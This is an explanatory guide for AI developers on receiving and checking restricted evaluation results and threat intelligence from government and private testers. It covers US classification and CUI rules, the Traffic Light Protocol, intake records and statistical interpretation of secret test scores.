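# How AI developers can check restricted information they cannot audit, declassify or overrule

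## Who gives AI developers restricted information, and what they cannot do with it

A government agency may tell an AI developer that its newest model failed a security test but decline to share the test. Failing usually means that the model did too well, for instance by breaking into more systems on a hacking test than the agency considers safe. Without knowing what the tasks were, how the agency graded them or how close the score was to the limit, the developer still has to decide whether to delay the release, which safeguards to add and what to tell customers.

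Since June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, has provided for a classified test of how well AI models can hack. Officials decide how much of the result a developer sees. Such a result is restricted information, meaning material that a developer may receive only on conditions that limit who sees it, how the developer uses it or what the developer says about it. Some restricted information is classified, which means that a government has formally determined that disclosing it would harm national security, and that only cleared people who need it may read it. Much of it is unclassified, but a nondisclosure agreement with a private testing company can restrict a result just as tightly. Breaking such an agreement can lead to a lawsuit, while leaking classified information can lead to prison. The originator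 is the body that issued the information and decides how it must be handled.

### What developers receive, and why originators hold back the rest

Evaluation results are the most familiar kind of restricted information. A tester runs a model through a set of tasks and reports a score, a verdict or a short description of what went wrong. In the United States, the government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department, and now also the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency. Private testing companies also produce results.

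Threat intelligence describes attacks and misuse, such as who is trying to steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or which accounts are using the model to write malware. It comes from intelligence agencies, police forces, security companies and rival developers. The developer often receives only an indicator, a sign such as an internet address, a file fingerprint or a pattern of questions, which it can look for in its own logs without learning how anyone obtained it. Two US measures of June 2026 should increase this sharing. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to form a voluntary clearinghouse with the AI industry to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that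 a separate directive told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, which they can hardly do without warning the companies about some of the threats they see.

Government-supplied advice gives developers a conclusion or recommendation without the evidence behind it, such as advice to refuse a class of chemistry question or to treat a flaw as urgent. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, when officials met several AI companies, the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies touching on cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A developer could use that assessment to decide how urgently to treat such a discovery, but CNA's report of the statement includes no evidence to check it against.

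The oldest reason for holding back the rest is to protect sources and methods. If a report quotes an attacker's private messages, the attacker learns that somebody is reading them. The same reasoning applies to tests. Hickok (2026) explained in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

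Tests also stop working once models have learned them. If test questions appear in a model's training text, its later score measures memory. Max Fenkell of the testing company Scale AI made this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about DualChem, a test Scale built with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale kept the data away from the models so that it could trust the scores. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions accurately; the best answered about 67%. The developer of one of those models can see such a score but presumably cannot review the questions its model got wrong.

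In chemistry, a synthesis question and its answer key can amount to a set of instructions, so a tester who shares the evidence for a bad result may spread the hazard the test was meant to measure. Other details are restricted for commercial reasons. Testing companies sell their tests, and a government tester that has examined five companies' unreleased models cannot show any of them the others' models.

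The reasons for restricting information last for different lengths of time. A tester can publish a question set after retiring it, and an agency can release a report once its source no longer needs protection, but instructions for making a nerve agent stay dangerous.

### Is it accurate, what does it cover, and who decides?

These three questions are easy to confuse. In an invented example, an agency reports that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks. The finding is accurate if the model did complete 12. It could be wrong if a faulty grading script counted a crashed program as a successful break-in, or if staff mixed up two versions of the model.

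Even if the number is right, it can mislead a developer, because every finding applies only to particular model versions, safeguards, tasks, conditions and dates. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see the models' underlying capabilities. A result of 12 out of 40 from such a model is weak evidence of how often the public product, with its filters on, would do the same.

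Who may decide is a separate question from what the evidence shows. Even if a developer became convinced that the agency had miscounted, the model's official status would stay the same until an official with the power to change it did so. Equally, an official's power to designate a model as dangerous is not evidence that the count was right. The powers to correct a report, release it and act on it may also belong to three different people.

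Still, how authority is divided affects how likely an error is to be found. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA Director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside party equipped to catch mistakes. This isn't evidence that the NSA has made any mistakes, but it does mean the NSA would have to notice its own.

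### What a classification marking means

A marking such as "Secret" determines who may read a document. It doesn't indicate how reliable the document is, but readers can easily assume it does because a secret report seems more authoritative than a public one.

The US rules come from the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), Executive Order 13526. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary, an official may classify information after determining that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. A mistaken report can meet that standard. For example, an inaccurate transcript of an intercepted phone call still reveals that the agency was listening. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* says presidents have typically used such orders to settle who may classify information, which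 levels and markings they may use, who gets access, and how and when information is declassified, but it does not list accuracy among these matters.

The IT Law Wiki's summary includes another condition that helps developers: the information must belong to the federal government, come from it or be under its control. A company that tests its own model with its own questions and uses no government material can ordinarily discuss the results freely. But any memo that restates a Secret finding takes on the Secret marking, even if a company employee wrote it and the rest of the memo is ordinary.

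Five terms recur in dealings between developers and originators.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Originator control | A recipient may not pass on, reuse or re-mark information without the originator's consent | A developer holding an NSA assessment may not forward it to its cloud provider until the NSA agrees |
| Authorised holder | A person who may lawfully hold a given piece of classified information | A cleared engineer whom the agency briefed on the result qualifies; her cleared colleague on another project does not |
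| Downgrading | Lowering the level of a classified document | An agency re-marks a Top Secret assessment as Secret, and more of the developer's cleared staff can read it |
| Declassification | Removing the classification altogether | An agency takes the marking off an old test report, and staff need no clearance to read it |
| Releasable version | A rewritten text that keeps the usable finding and leaves out protected sources and methods | A report on an intercepted conversation becomes one line: "Expect attempts to steal model weights through contractors' accounts" |

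Originator control limits what a developer can do more than any other restriction. Executive Order 12958, an earlier classification order that has since been revoked, defined "control" as the authority of the agency that originates information, or its successor, to regulate access to it. Without the originator's consent, the recipient may not show the material to an outside expert, quote it in a public safety report or use it in another project. The rule is most limiting when the developer doubts the information, because the natural way to check a surprising claim is to show it to somebody who knows more.

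Under US rules, an authorised holder must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. Seniority does not replace any of these, so a chief executive who lacks a clearance may have to act on a finding that one of her engineers has read but is not allowed to describe to her.

No developer can downgrade or declassify anything. Section 3.1 of Executive Order 13526, which emptywheel's *Obama's new classification policy the good and the bad* (2010) reproduces, gives that power to the official who authorised the classification and still holds the same position, that official's successor, or a supervisor of either, provided they have original classification authority. Officials who have been delegated the power in writing can also use it. The White House assigned formally requested declassification reviews to the originating agency.

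A releasable version is therefore often the best a developer can hope for. Intelligence agencies call it a tearline because the shareable text was put below a line where a reader could tear the page. Staff need no clearance to read it and can act on it the same day, but it is hard to check because the agency cut out the evidence.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The longest-running US channel for evaluation results is a set of voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI. CAISI began under President Biden in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged its main role to be more or less the same afterwards. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which FedScoop was describing as "recently renamed"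 by late October 2026. The agreements predate that change, so CAISI is still the more useful name when discussing them.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release. By then, according to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. A "CAISI result" may therefore have several agencies as its originators, each with information to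 protect.

Companies with far more money and computing power than CAISI may still want its help because of its expertise. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Microsoft's Natasha Crampton on CAISI's "technical, scientific and national security expertise". A company cannot get the national security expertise by hiring, and it is the most likely of the three to come with restrictions. The article also quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that big technology companies have for rigorous testing. A developer therefore has some reason to trust CAISI's knowledge of threats more than the thoroughness of its testing.

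The May 2026 agreements also allow classified testing. In June 2025, the Commerce Department had given CAISI the task of leading unclassified evaluations, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. NIST wrote that the new agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* made the stronger claim that the models "will be tested" in such environments. NIST's wording is safer to rely on, and it does not promise classified tests, so a developer cannot assume that a given result came from one. NIST also mentioned information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, which implies that some findings go back to the company. Its announcement does not say which findings, in what form, or whether staff without clearances may read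 them.

CAISI's position has weakened since. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that CAISI had $10 million a year in funding and no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the findings could be altered or muted, while others think that closeness to the president might bring money and attention. The end of publication may matter more to developers than either possibility, because published evaluations of other models were one of the few things they could compare their own private results with.

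The United Kingdom's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too tests models by agreement with their developers, and no UK statute yet requires a company to hand one over. The Associated Press reported that its budget was about eight times CAISI's. A developer that lets both bodies test the same model receives findings from two originators, and permission from one to share its findings does not cover the other's.

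### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave three officials 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the Director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the Director of CISA. They had to consult several others, including the Secretary of Commerce acting through the Director of NIST. CAISI, which holds the testing agreements, is part of NIST, but the order does not name it, so it has at most an indirect say in the classified test.

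The process must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to setting the threshold. Hickok and the Federation of American Scientists think it also covers the decision about each individual model, and the order names nobody else to make that decision.

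The developer's participation is voluntary. Under section 3(b), it may ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section may be read as authorising compulsory licensing or pre-clearance, so a designation does not block a release. It mainly identifies the models that the government would like to see first.

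Under the order, developers give access to a model for "up to 30 days" before its planned release to other trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) described this as access 30 days before release to any other organisation, omitting that 30 days is the maximum. The article also included comments from a post on X by David Sacks, a former White House adviser. He wrote that an earlier draft had 90 days, that the 30 are calendar days, and that the framework is meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". The last two points are not in the order, so a developer that skips the process because its new model is only an incremental update is relying on Sacks's post.

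The order's only language on what a developer gets back is "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This phrase covers the assessments, so it does not entitle a developer to the test itself. The order assigns nobody to decide what is appropriate. It sets no deadline, does not require reasons or a releasable version, and provides no procedure for disputing a result. Hickok presumed that participating companies would learn their own scores, but raised the possibility that developers without security clearances might not. She also pointed out that the order requires no unclassified summary even for Congress. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a company that receives nothing cannot use that phrase as grounds to sue.

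The order provides more fully for protecting a developer's secrets than for telling the developer what the government found. When a developer hands over a covered model, the government's access is subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property requirements, and to limits on use and disclosure.

No later act appears to have changed this text, though several related ones have followed. The best known is Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute, places no obligation on private parties and does not require agencies to alter earlier presidential actions. On the same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and on 4 October the president announced a Super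 Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a one-page voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. At the December meeting that CNA reported, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Those auditors will work for the companies, and hiring them does not give anyone access to a classified benchmark.

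The change that matters most to developers may be in a voluntary framework that outsiders cannot read. An official said in August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but the White House still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At least one of its terms is narrower than the order. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reported that the White House had told leading developers that the framework would exclude models with publicly available weights, a distinction the order does not make. In the same article, Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that talks with developers were under way but did not confirm that any company had yet given the agency an unreleased model. Any rule on what a tested developer may learn about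 its own result is presumably in that framework or in the terms each company negotiates.

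## Agreeing the terms before accepting restricted information

A developer has the most say over the terms before it receives any restricted information, because the originator usually still wants something from the developer then, such as early access to a model. Once an engineer has read the information, she has to protect it even if the terms turn out to be bad.

Executive Order 14409 does not spell out the terms that protect a developer's model, which leaves them open to negotiation. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advised developers to scrutinise these terms before opting in. A developer can use the same negotiation to ask what it will be told about its result. It may have less bargaining power later, because Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once many companies join, and an agency has little reason to make concessions to a company that cannot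 realistically stay out.

Developers have less bargaining power when the restricted information is threat intelligence. An agency that warns a company about a theft in progress is doing it a favour, and negotiating terms at that point gives the thief more time to copy files. Developers are better off signing a standing agreement beforehand.

### Intake, step by step

A lawyer or security officer should run intake from the cover note, before anyone opens the finding itself.

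1. Identify the originator and the legal basis. The sender may only be passing on another body's finding. Most US classification rests on an executive order, but nuclear weapons information falls under the Atomic Energy Act, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* points out. Other restrictions rest on a contract, or on nothing more than a request.
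2. Read the markings, and ask about any that are missing or unfamiliar.
3. List the people who may read the finding and the systems that may store it.
4. Write down the permitted uses. "Internal use" is too vague, because it could mean briefing the board or training a model.
5. Accept, accept in part or decline. A company that accepts in part might take the conclusion and leave the attack details with the agency.

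Declining restricted information is sometimes sensible. If researchers are about to publish their own work on a weakness, reading a secret report on it could leave them unable to show which ideas were theirs.

The answers at steps 3 and 4 depend mainly on which of four regimes applies.

| Regime | Who may be told | Training a filter on it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Cleared people who need it, in a company the government has also approved | Assume no, unless the originator agrees in writing | Prosecution, civil action or loss of clearance |
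| Controlled unclassified information | People with a lawful government purpose, unless the agency adds a limit | Unsettled, so ask for written permission | Whatever the underlying law or the agreement sets |
| Traffic Light Protocol | From named individuals to everyone, depending on the label | Allowed if the filter does not spread the information beyond the label | Lost trust and fewer warnings, plus any contractual penalty |
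| Confidentiality contract | The people the contract allows | Only if the permitted purpose covers it | Damages, a court order or an end to testing |

### Classified information

An employee cannot read a classified result on her company's behalf until the government has approved both her and the company, according to a copy of the industrial security rule on CustomsMobile. The company's approval is called a facility clearance. Under the version of the rule on eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the company's access must meet a legitimate government need and be consistent with national security. A company's wish to see its own test result may not be enough, so it needs an agency that wants it to have access.

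The rule covers contractors, licensees, grantees and certificate holders (Federal Register, 2020). A developer with only a voluntary testing agreement is not obviously any of these, so it should ask which agency would sponsor its clearance and on what basis.

Permission to read restricted information is separate from permission to keep it. Under a related regulation on CustomsMobile, an approved company may access classified information but may keep it only after a further decision about the company's safeguards. An engineer may therefore have to read the result in a government room and return without notes.

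The regulations on eCFR require a cleared company to have a senior management official who stays fully informed about its classified work and makes decisions based on classified threat reporting. This should mean that at least one person with real power in the company can read the restricted information. However, when a subsidiary does all the classified work, the government may exclude the parent company from access instead of assessing it. If the parent's executives control the release date, they would have to set it without reading the finding.

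The markings determine whom a developer must ask about wider sharing. Under section 4.1(i) of *Executive Order 13526*, an agency may pass another agency's classified information to an eligible US entity without the originator's consent, unless the originator has marked it as needing consent. Only agencies have this permission, but if CISA has given a developer an NSA finding without that marking, CISA could send the finding to a cleared reviewer itself. If the finding has the marking, the NSA must agree first. Special access programmes also limit some material to a small number of readers because ordinary clearance rules do not protect it well enough, so a Top Secret clearance alone does not let an engineer read it.

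The order requires agencies to control how people process, store and reproduce classified information. It does not mention training AI models, but any training on classified information would presumably have to run on a government-approved system. If the finished filter could reveal what was in the finding, the filter would probably be classified too, and the developer could not run it in a public product.

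Section 4.2(b) lets an agency head or a designee disclose classified information to people who are not cleared in an emergency that threatens life or the defence of the homeland. The information stays classified. A developer cannot invoke this provision itself, but it can find out in advance whom to contact outside working hours.

Anyone who receives access must have training on the criminal, civil and administrative sanctions for failing to protect the information. The nondisclosure agreement adds a contractual duty. According to a government booklet archived by The Black Vault, this contract helps the United States bring civil or administrative action over a disclosure.

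### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. A result from an unclassified CAISI test could qualify. The CUI rule, in eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), binds companies only through agreements. These must require the company to follow the rule and report any failure to do so, and must state that misuse can bring penalties under other laws. If an agency shares CUI without an agreement, it must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protecting it.

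Agencies may not add handling restrictions to these agreements beyond those the CUI programme permits. A developer that finds an unusual secrecy clause in a draft can therefore ask which authority permits it. The developer cannot enforce this rule against the government in court, so asking helps only if an official is willing to answer.

CUI markings are more informative than many other labels. Each document must identify the agency that designated it and, where feasible, give a date or event on which control ends. After that, a recipient can stop treating the document as CUI without asking anyone, but still needs separate authority to publish it. The duty to protect CUI applies even when the marking is missing, and each agency must provide a contact for people who receive unmarked or badly marked material.

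Companies must normally store CUI on systems that meet a NIST security standard, SP 800-171. The rule incorporates the 2015 edition, with updates to January 2016, so the agreement should specify which edition the developer has to meet.

It is unclear whether the rule on controlled unclassified information (CUI) allows a developer to train a filter on it. The rule lets recipients copy CUI for a lawful government purpose, but the copying equipment must either not retain the data or be wiped afterwards. The drafters had printers and scanners in mind. A model that can repeat passages from its training text has arguably retained them, and wiping a model is much harder than wiping a printer. The rule also treats a paraphrase in a new document as re-use of the original, so training examples that paraphrase a CUI report are probably CUI too.

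Information that a company holds in its own systems is not controlled unclassified information (CUI) if it neither came from the government nor was created for the government. Before accepting a finding, the developer should date and lock its own results on the same subject so that it can later show they were its own.

FindLaw's *Sanctions for misuse of CUI* reproduces a provision that requires agencies to apply whatever sanctions the underlying law establishes. Two documents with the same CUI banner can therefore expose a company to different penalties, so the intake officer has to ask which law applies to each.

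More companies may soon need to work this way. In June 2026 the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes US government purchasing rules, proposed that civilian agencies' contractors take on duties that had traditionally applied to defence contractors, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). Skadden's *Big Changes Coming for Government Contractors* (2026) reports that all federal contractors handling CUI would have to meet Revision 3 of SP 800-171. Bidders would learn before the award that a contract involves CUI, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Start Spreading the News* (2026). Because the proposal concerns procurement, it would more clearly affect developers that sell to the government than those that only volunteer for tests. EDUCAUSE (2026), a higher-education technology association, asked the council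 to define what counts as "clear evidence" that information is probably unmarked or mismarked CUI, which an intake officer must also decide when a test result is unlabelled.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams label much of the threat intelligence they exchange with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). It has a stricter and a looser version of amber:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
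- TLP:AMBER+STRICT may go to people inside the recipient's organisation who need it.
- TLP:AMBER may also go to the organisation's clients who need it.
- TLP:GREEN may go to the wider security community.
- TLP:CLEAR may go to anyone.

Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, states in its version of the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* that the source can add further limits, which recipients must follow. Under CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*, anyone who wants to share information more widely than its label allows needs the source's explicit permission.

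AI companies could misread the word "clients" in the rules for sharing AMBER information. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the official standard, defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, which does not obviously include chatbot subscribers. INCIBE's looser wording covers customers who need the information to protect themselves. A developer should ask the source before sending an AMBER warning to its customers.

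CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the protocol as a way to communicate sharing permissions, but the protocol does not specify what a recipient may build with the information. A developer could presumably put AMBER+STRICT indicators into a filter on its own servers, but would need permission to ship that filter to a customer's data centre if the customer could extract the indicators. With TLP:RED, even loading the material into a shared training system would expose it to colleagues who are not allowed to see it.

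### Confidentiality contracts

A confidentiality contract with a private tester gives a developer the most room to negotiate, because no government rule fixes its terms. The most important clause defines the permitted purpose. A contract that allows use of the results "to evaluate the model" does not clearly allow the developer to train a filter on them, and a tester that wants to reuse its questions has good reason to refuse permission for that training.

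The developer should also check how long the duty lasts, whether the contract caps damages, and whether it may still give a regulator or court information that the law requires it to disclose.

### What to request with any finding

A developer should ask for seven details with every finding, even if it expects the originator to refuse some of them:

- The exact model version, and which safeguards were on.
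- The number and type of tasks.
- The effort the testers spent getting the model to perform, including attempts, tools and time.
- The scoring rule.
- The dates of the test.
- The originator's confidence in the finding, and what that level means.
- What the originator left out, described in general terms.

The meaning of a score depends on the testing effort and the scoring rule. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 10% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. If the testers allow one attempt, the model has a 10% chance of passing. If they allow ten and count any success as a pass, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both numbers are correct, but a developer that sees only "65%" may badly misjudge how reliably the model would work for an attacker.

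An originator that will not share its transcripts may still be willing to confirm that they exist. A later reviewer would then at least know what to ask for.

### Clauses worth seeking

The following five clauses are proposals, not wording from a published agreement between a developer and a government tester.

**A releasable version.** The originator supplies one, ideally on the same day as the full finding.

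Under the terms, the originator tells the developer within a fixed period, such as ten working days, if it changes the score, the model version or the scope. Otherwise the developer may keep a safeguard for years because of a mistake that the originator has already fixed.

The terms should name a contact who can put questions to the testers. The CUI rule also requires a contact, but that person gives instructions about markings and need not know anything about the test.

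The terms include a **review date**, on which the originator confirms, revises or withdraws the finding. A decontrol date for controlled unclassified information (CUI) ends the secrecy but doesn't show whether the finding still holds.

The agreement should specify which outside reviewers are authorised to see the evidence, since originator control can otherwise prevent the developer from consulting anyone.

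Neither the CUI rule nor Executive Order 14409 requires an agency to accept any of these terms. If an agency will grant only one, notice of corrections is probably the best choice, because it reveals no source or method and the developer has no other reliable way to learn that a secret finding has changed.

### Compartments inside the company

A compartment is a named group of staff with its own storage and rules about what information may leave it. Good terms are of little use without a compartment. One that is too small can do as much damage as one that leaks.

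Some companies will start with a single cleared employee. If she misreads the result, no colleague can catch the mistake, and if she leaves, no one at the company can read the findings. A developer should aim for at least two cleared employees, one who understands the test and one who can change the release plan. Clearances take time, so the developer needs to start the process well before the first finding arrives.

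Engineers outside the compartment often work from a paraphrase of the restricted finding. Suppose the finding concerns a model that steals passwords after breaking into a server. Someone cleared to read it tries to be discreet and tells the filter team to "be careful with passwords". The team then blocks people who ask how to reset their own accounts, and the attack still works. The paraphrase may also be a breach, because it restates restricted information. Wording that the originator has approved avoids both problems.

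An AI company's best specialist on a topic may not be a US citizen, and US security clearances are ordinarily open only to citizens. The CUI rule has no general citizenship test, but the designating agency, and no one else, can add an approved limit on who receives a document. Export controls may apply separately. A manager who excludes foreign colleagues from all CUI as a precaution may therefore be excluding the right expert for no reason. Developers based outside the United States first have to decide whether to share their models at all. Ropes & Gray noted that giving a model to the NSA for classified evaluation may raise concerns in a developer's home country.

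AI companies can also leak restricted text in an unusual way, through their training data. An employee might paste a restricted report into the company's own chatbot to get a summary, the service would log the conversation, and a training team might sample the logs months later. Deleting the log does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The company may have to revert to an earlier copy of the model, and an agreement under the CUI rule would require it to report the lapse to the agency. Compartment systems should therefore have no connection to internal assistants or training pipelines. Putting a distinctive string of characters in every restricted file would also let staff search the logs for restricted text.

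### A vague notice becomes an intake record

In an invented example, an agency's liaison office emails a developer: "SENSITIVE, DO NOT FORWARD. Testing found concerning cyber capability in your latest model. We recommend stronger safeguards before wider release."

"Sensitive" is not an approved CUI marking, but the contents could still be CUI. The intake officer moves the email to restricted storage, tells the two people who opened it not to discuss it, and sends the agency her questions. After two exchanges, she has the following record.

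| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Originator | The agency's test team; the liaison office only forwarded the finding |
| Basis and marking | CUI under the testing agreement; the agency reissued the notice with the correct marking and an end date of 1 March 2027 |
| Readers and systems | Six named employees and one isolated server |
| Permitted uses | Release planning and adjusting safeguards; the agency has not yet decided on training |
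| Model and safeguards | The 3 August version, with its misuse filter switched off |
| Tasks | 30 tasks, all involving known flaws in web software |
| Effort | Ten attempts per task, after two weeks of work on prompts and tools |
| Scoring rule and result | A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds; the model solved 18 |
| Test dates | 10 to 21 August |
| Stated confidence | "Moderate", with no explanation |
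| Left out | Task texts, transcripts and the success rate per attempt |
| Contact and review | A named member of the test team; review on 1 December |
| Decision | Accepted in part: the developer took the summary and postponed a briefing on the transcripts until a second reader could attend |

The developer still cannot confirm that the model solved 18 tasks. But it now knows that "concerning cyber capability" refers to one version of the model, without its filter, attacking web software with ten tries at each task. The safeguards team can start by testing whether the filter stops that kind of attack, and the release team knows that the notice contains no evidence about the model with its filter on.

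## Checking evaluation results when the test is secret

A completed intake record contains only the originator's claims about its test. Without seeing the secret tasks, the developer can check some of those claims against its own files and others by testing the model again. It should first confirm which model the originator tested, because a mistake there would make the other checks pointless.

### Which model, and with which safeguards

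The developer compares the version named in the finding with its own release records. If the originator ran its own copy of the weights, the two sides can compare file fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. If the testers used the developer's servers, the developer can ask which model name their software requested.

The developer can also send the testers a few harmless prompts and ask for the replies. If the misuse filter is on, a prompt that it always blocks should come back blocked. The replies only reflect the testers' setup on the day they run the prompts, so the developer also needs to know whether the testers have changed anything since the test.

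Safeguards can change a model's score by making it refuse tasks. Suppose a model passes 6 tasks, fails 6 and refuses 8. It scores 30% if the testers count refusals as failures and 50% if they leave them out. The lower figure is some evidence of how the model behaves with its safeguards on, but it is a poor measure of what the model could do without them.

Confirming the version and safeguards establishes what the finding applies to. The testers may still have graded the answers wrongly.

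### Test times and usage logs

When testers use the developer's servers, the developer's logs may record when each request arrived, which version answered it, how much text the model processed and whether the request failed. If the terms allow it, the developer can compare these records with the originator's test times. Requests that went to a version other than the one named in the finding would show that the finding has the wrong scope. The amount of text also roughly indicates how much effort the testers made.

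Failed requests can distort a score. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it mostly keeps private. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that when Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on 48 of the hardest problems in July 2025, 8 of them ran into connection errors. Epoch sent those straight to scoring, which generally meant they counted as wrong. Grok 4's published score was 2%. Epoch disclosed the errors, but a developer that received only the score would not have known that they affected a sixth of the problems.

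The logs may also contain the secret questions. Reading the questions could break the agreement, and training on them would teach the next model the test. An employee outside the training teams should therefore extract only the times, version names, amounts of text and error codes. If the company deletes its logs on a schedule, she should do this soon after the finding arrives.

These records can't show whether the grading was right, and they may not separate graded tasks from the testers' practice runs. If an agency ran the model on its own computers, the developer has no logs and must ask the agency for the same figures.

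### Summary statistics

An originator can reveal a good deal about a test without revealing any of its questions. Besides the details it requested at intake, the developer should ask for:

- the number of tasks that ended in a refusal or a technical error
- the passes in each broad category of task
- the change in the score when the testers repeated the test
- any scores that the testers estimated instead of measuring
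- whether anyone has solved each task and had the grader accept the answer.

Evaluators already publish some of these details. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit on a chemistry benchmark and GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3%. It also states the reasoning setting and that the benchmark has 99 problems. If the problems carry equal weight, each is worth about one percentage point, so a reader can see that the gap between the two models is about one problem's worth of credit.

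Readers can easily overlook whether a score is an estimate. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, and listed its score on a hacking benchmark as 32%. In a note under the results, CAISI explains that it estimated this figure statistically from some of the benchmark's 285 tasks. Without the note, a reader would assume that the model had attempted all of them.

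CAISI also ran GPQA-Diamond, a public test of science questions, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported, to rule out errors in its setup. Developers could ask other testers to do the same. A matching score means the tester is probably running the model properly, but it is weaker evidence that hacking tasks were run properly, because those also depend on tools that a question-and-answer test doesn't use.

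Summary statistics come from the same people as the finding, so they can contain the same mistakes. They are most useful when they are inconsistent, for example when the passes in each category add up to 17 but the report gives a total of 18.

### A model that passes 9 of 20 tasks

In a hypothetical example, an agency considers a model dangerous if it can complete at least 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. The agency gives the model 20 secret tasks. The model passes 9 of them, or 45%, so the agency reports that the model is below the threshold.

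Twenty tasks are only a sample of the tasks the agency could have set. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to work out which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with a result like this. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 passes out of 20, the interval runs from about 26% to 66%. The threshold is well inside that range, so the result does not show whether the model is above or below it. A model that succeeds on half of all such tasks would pass 9 or fewer out of 20 about 41% of the time, and even one with a true rate of 60% would do so about 13% of the time.

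With 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would exclude 50% only if the model passed 5 or fewer, or 15 or more. If the model kept scoring 45%, the agency would need about 385 tasks to show that the model's true pass rate was below 50%. A developer told only "below threshold" can't tell that the result was this uncertain.

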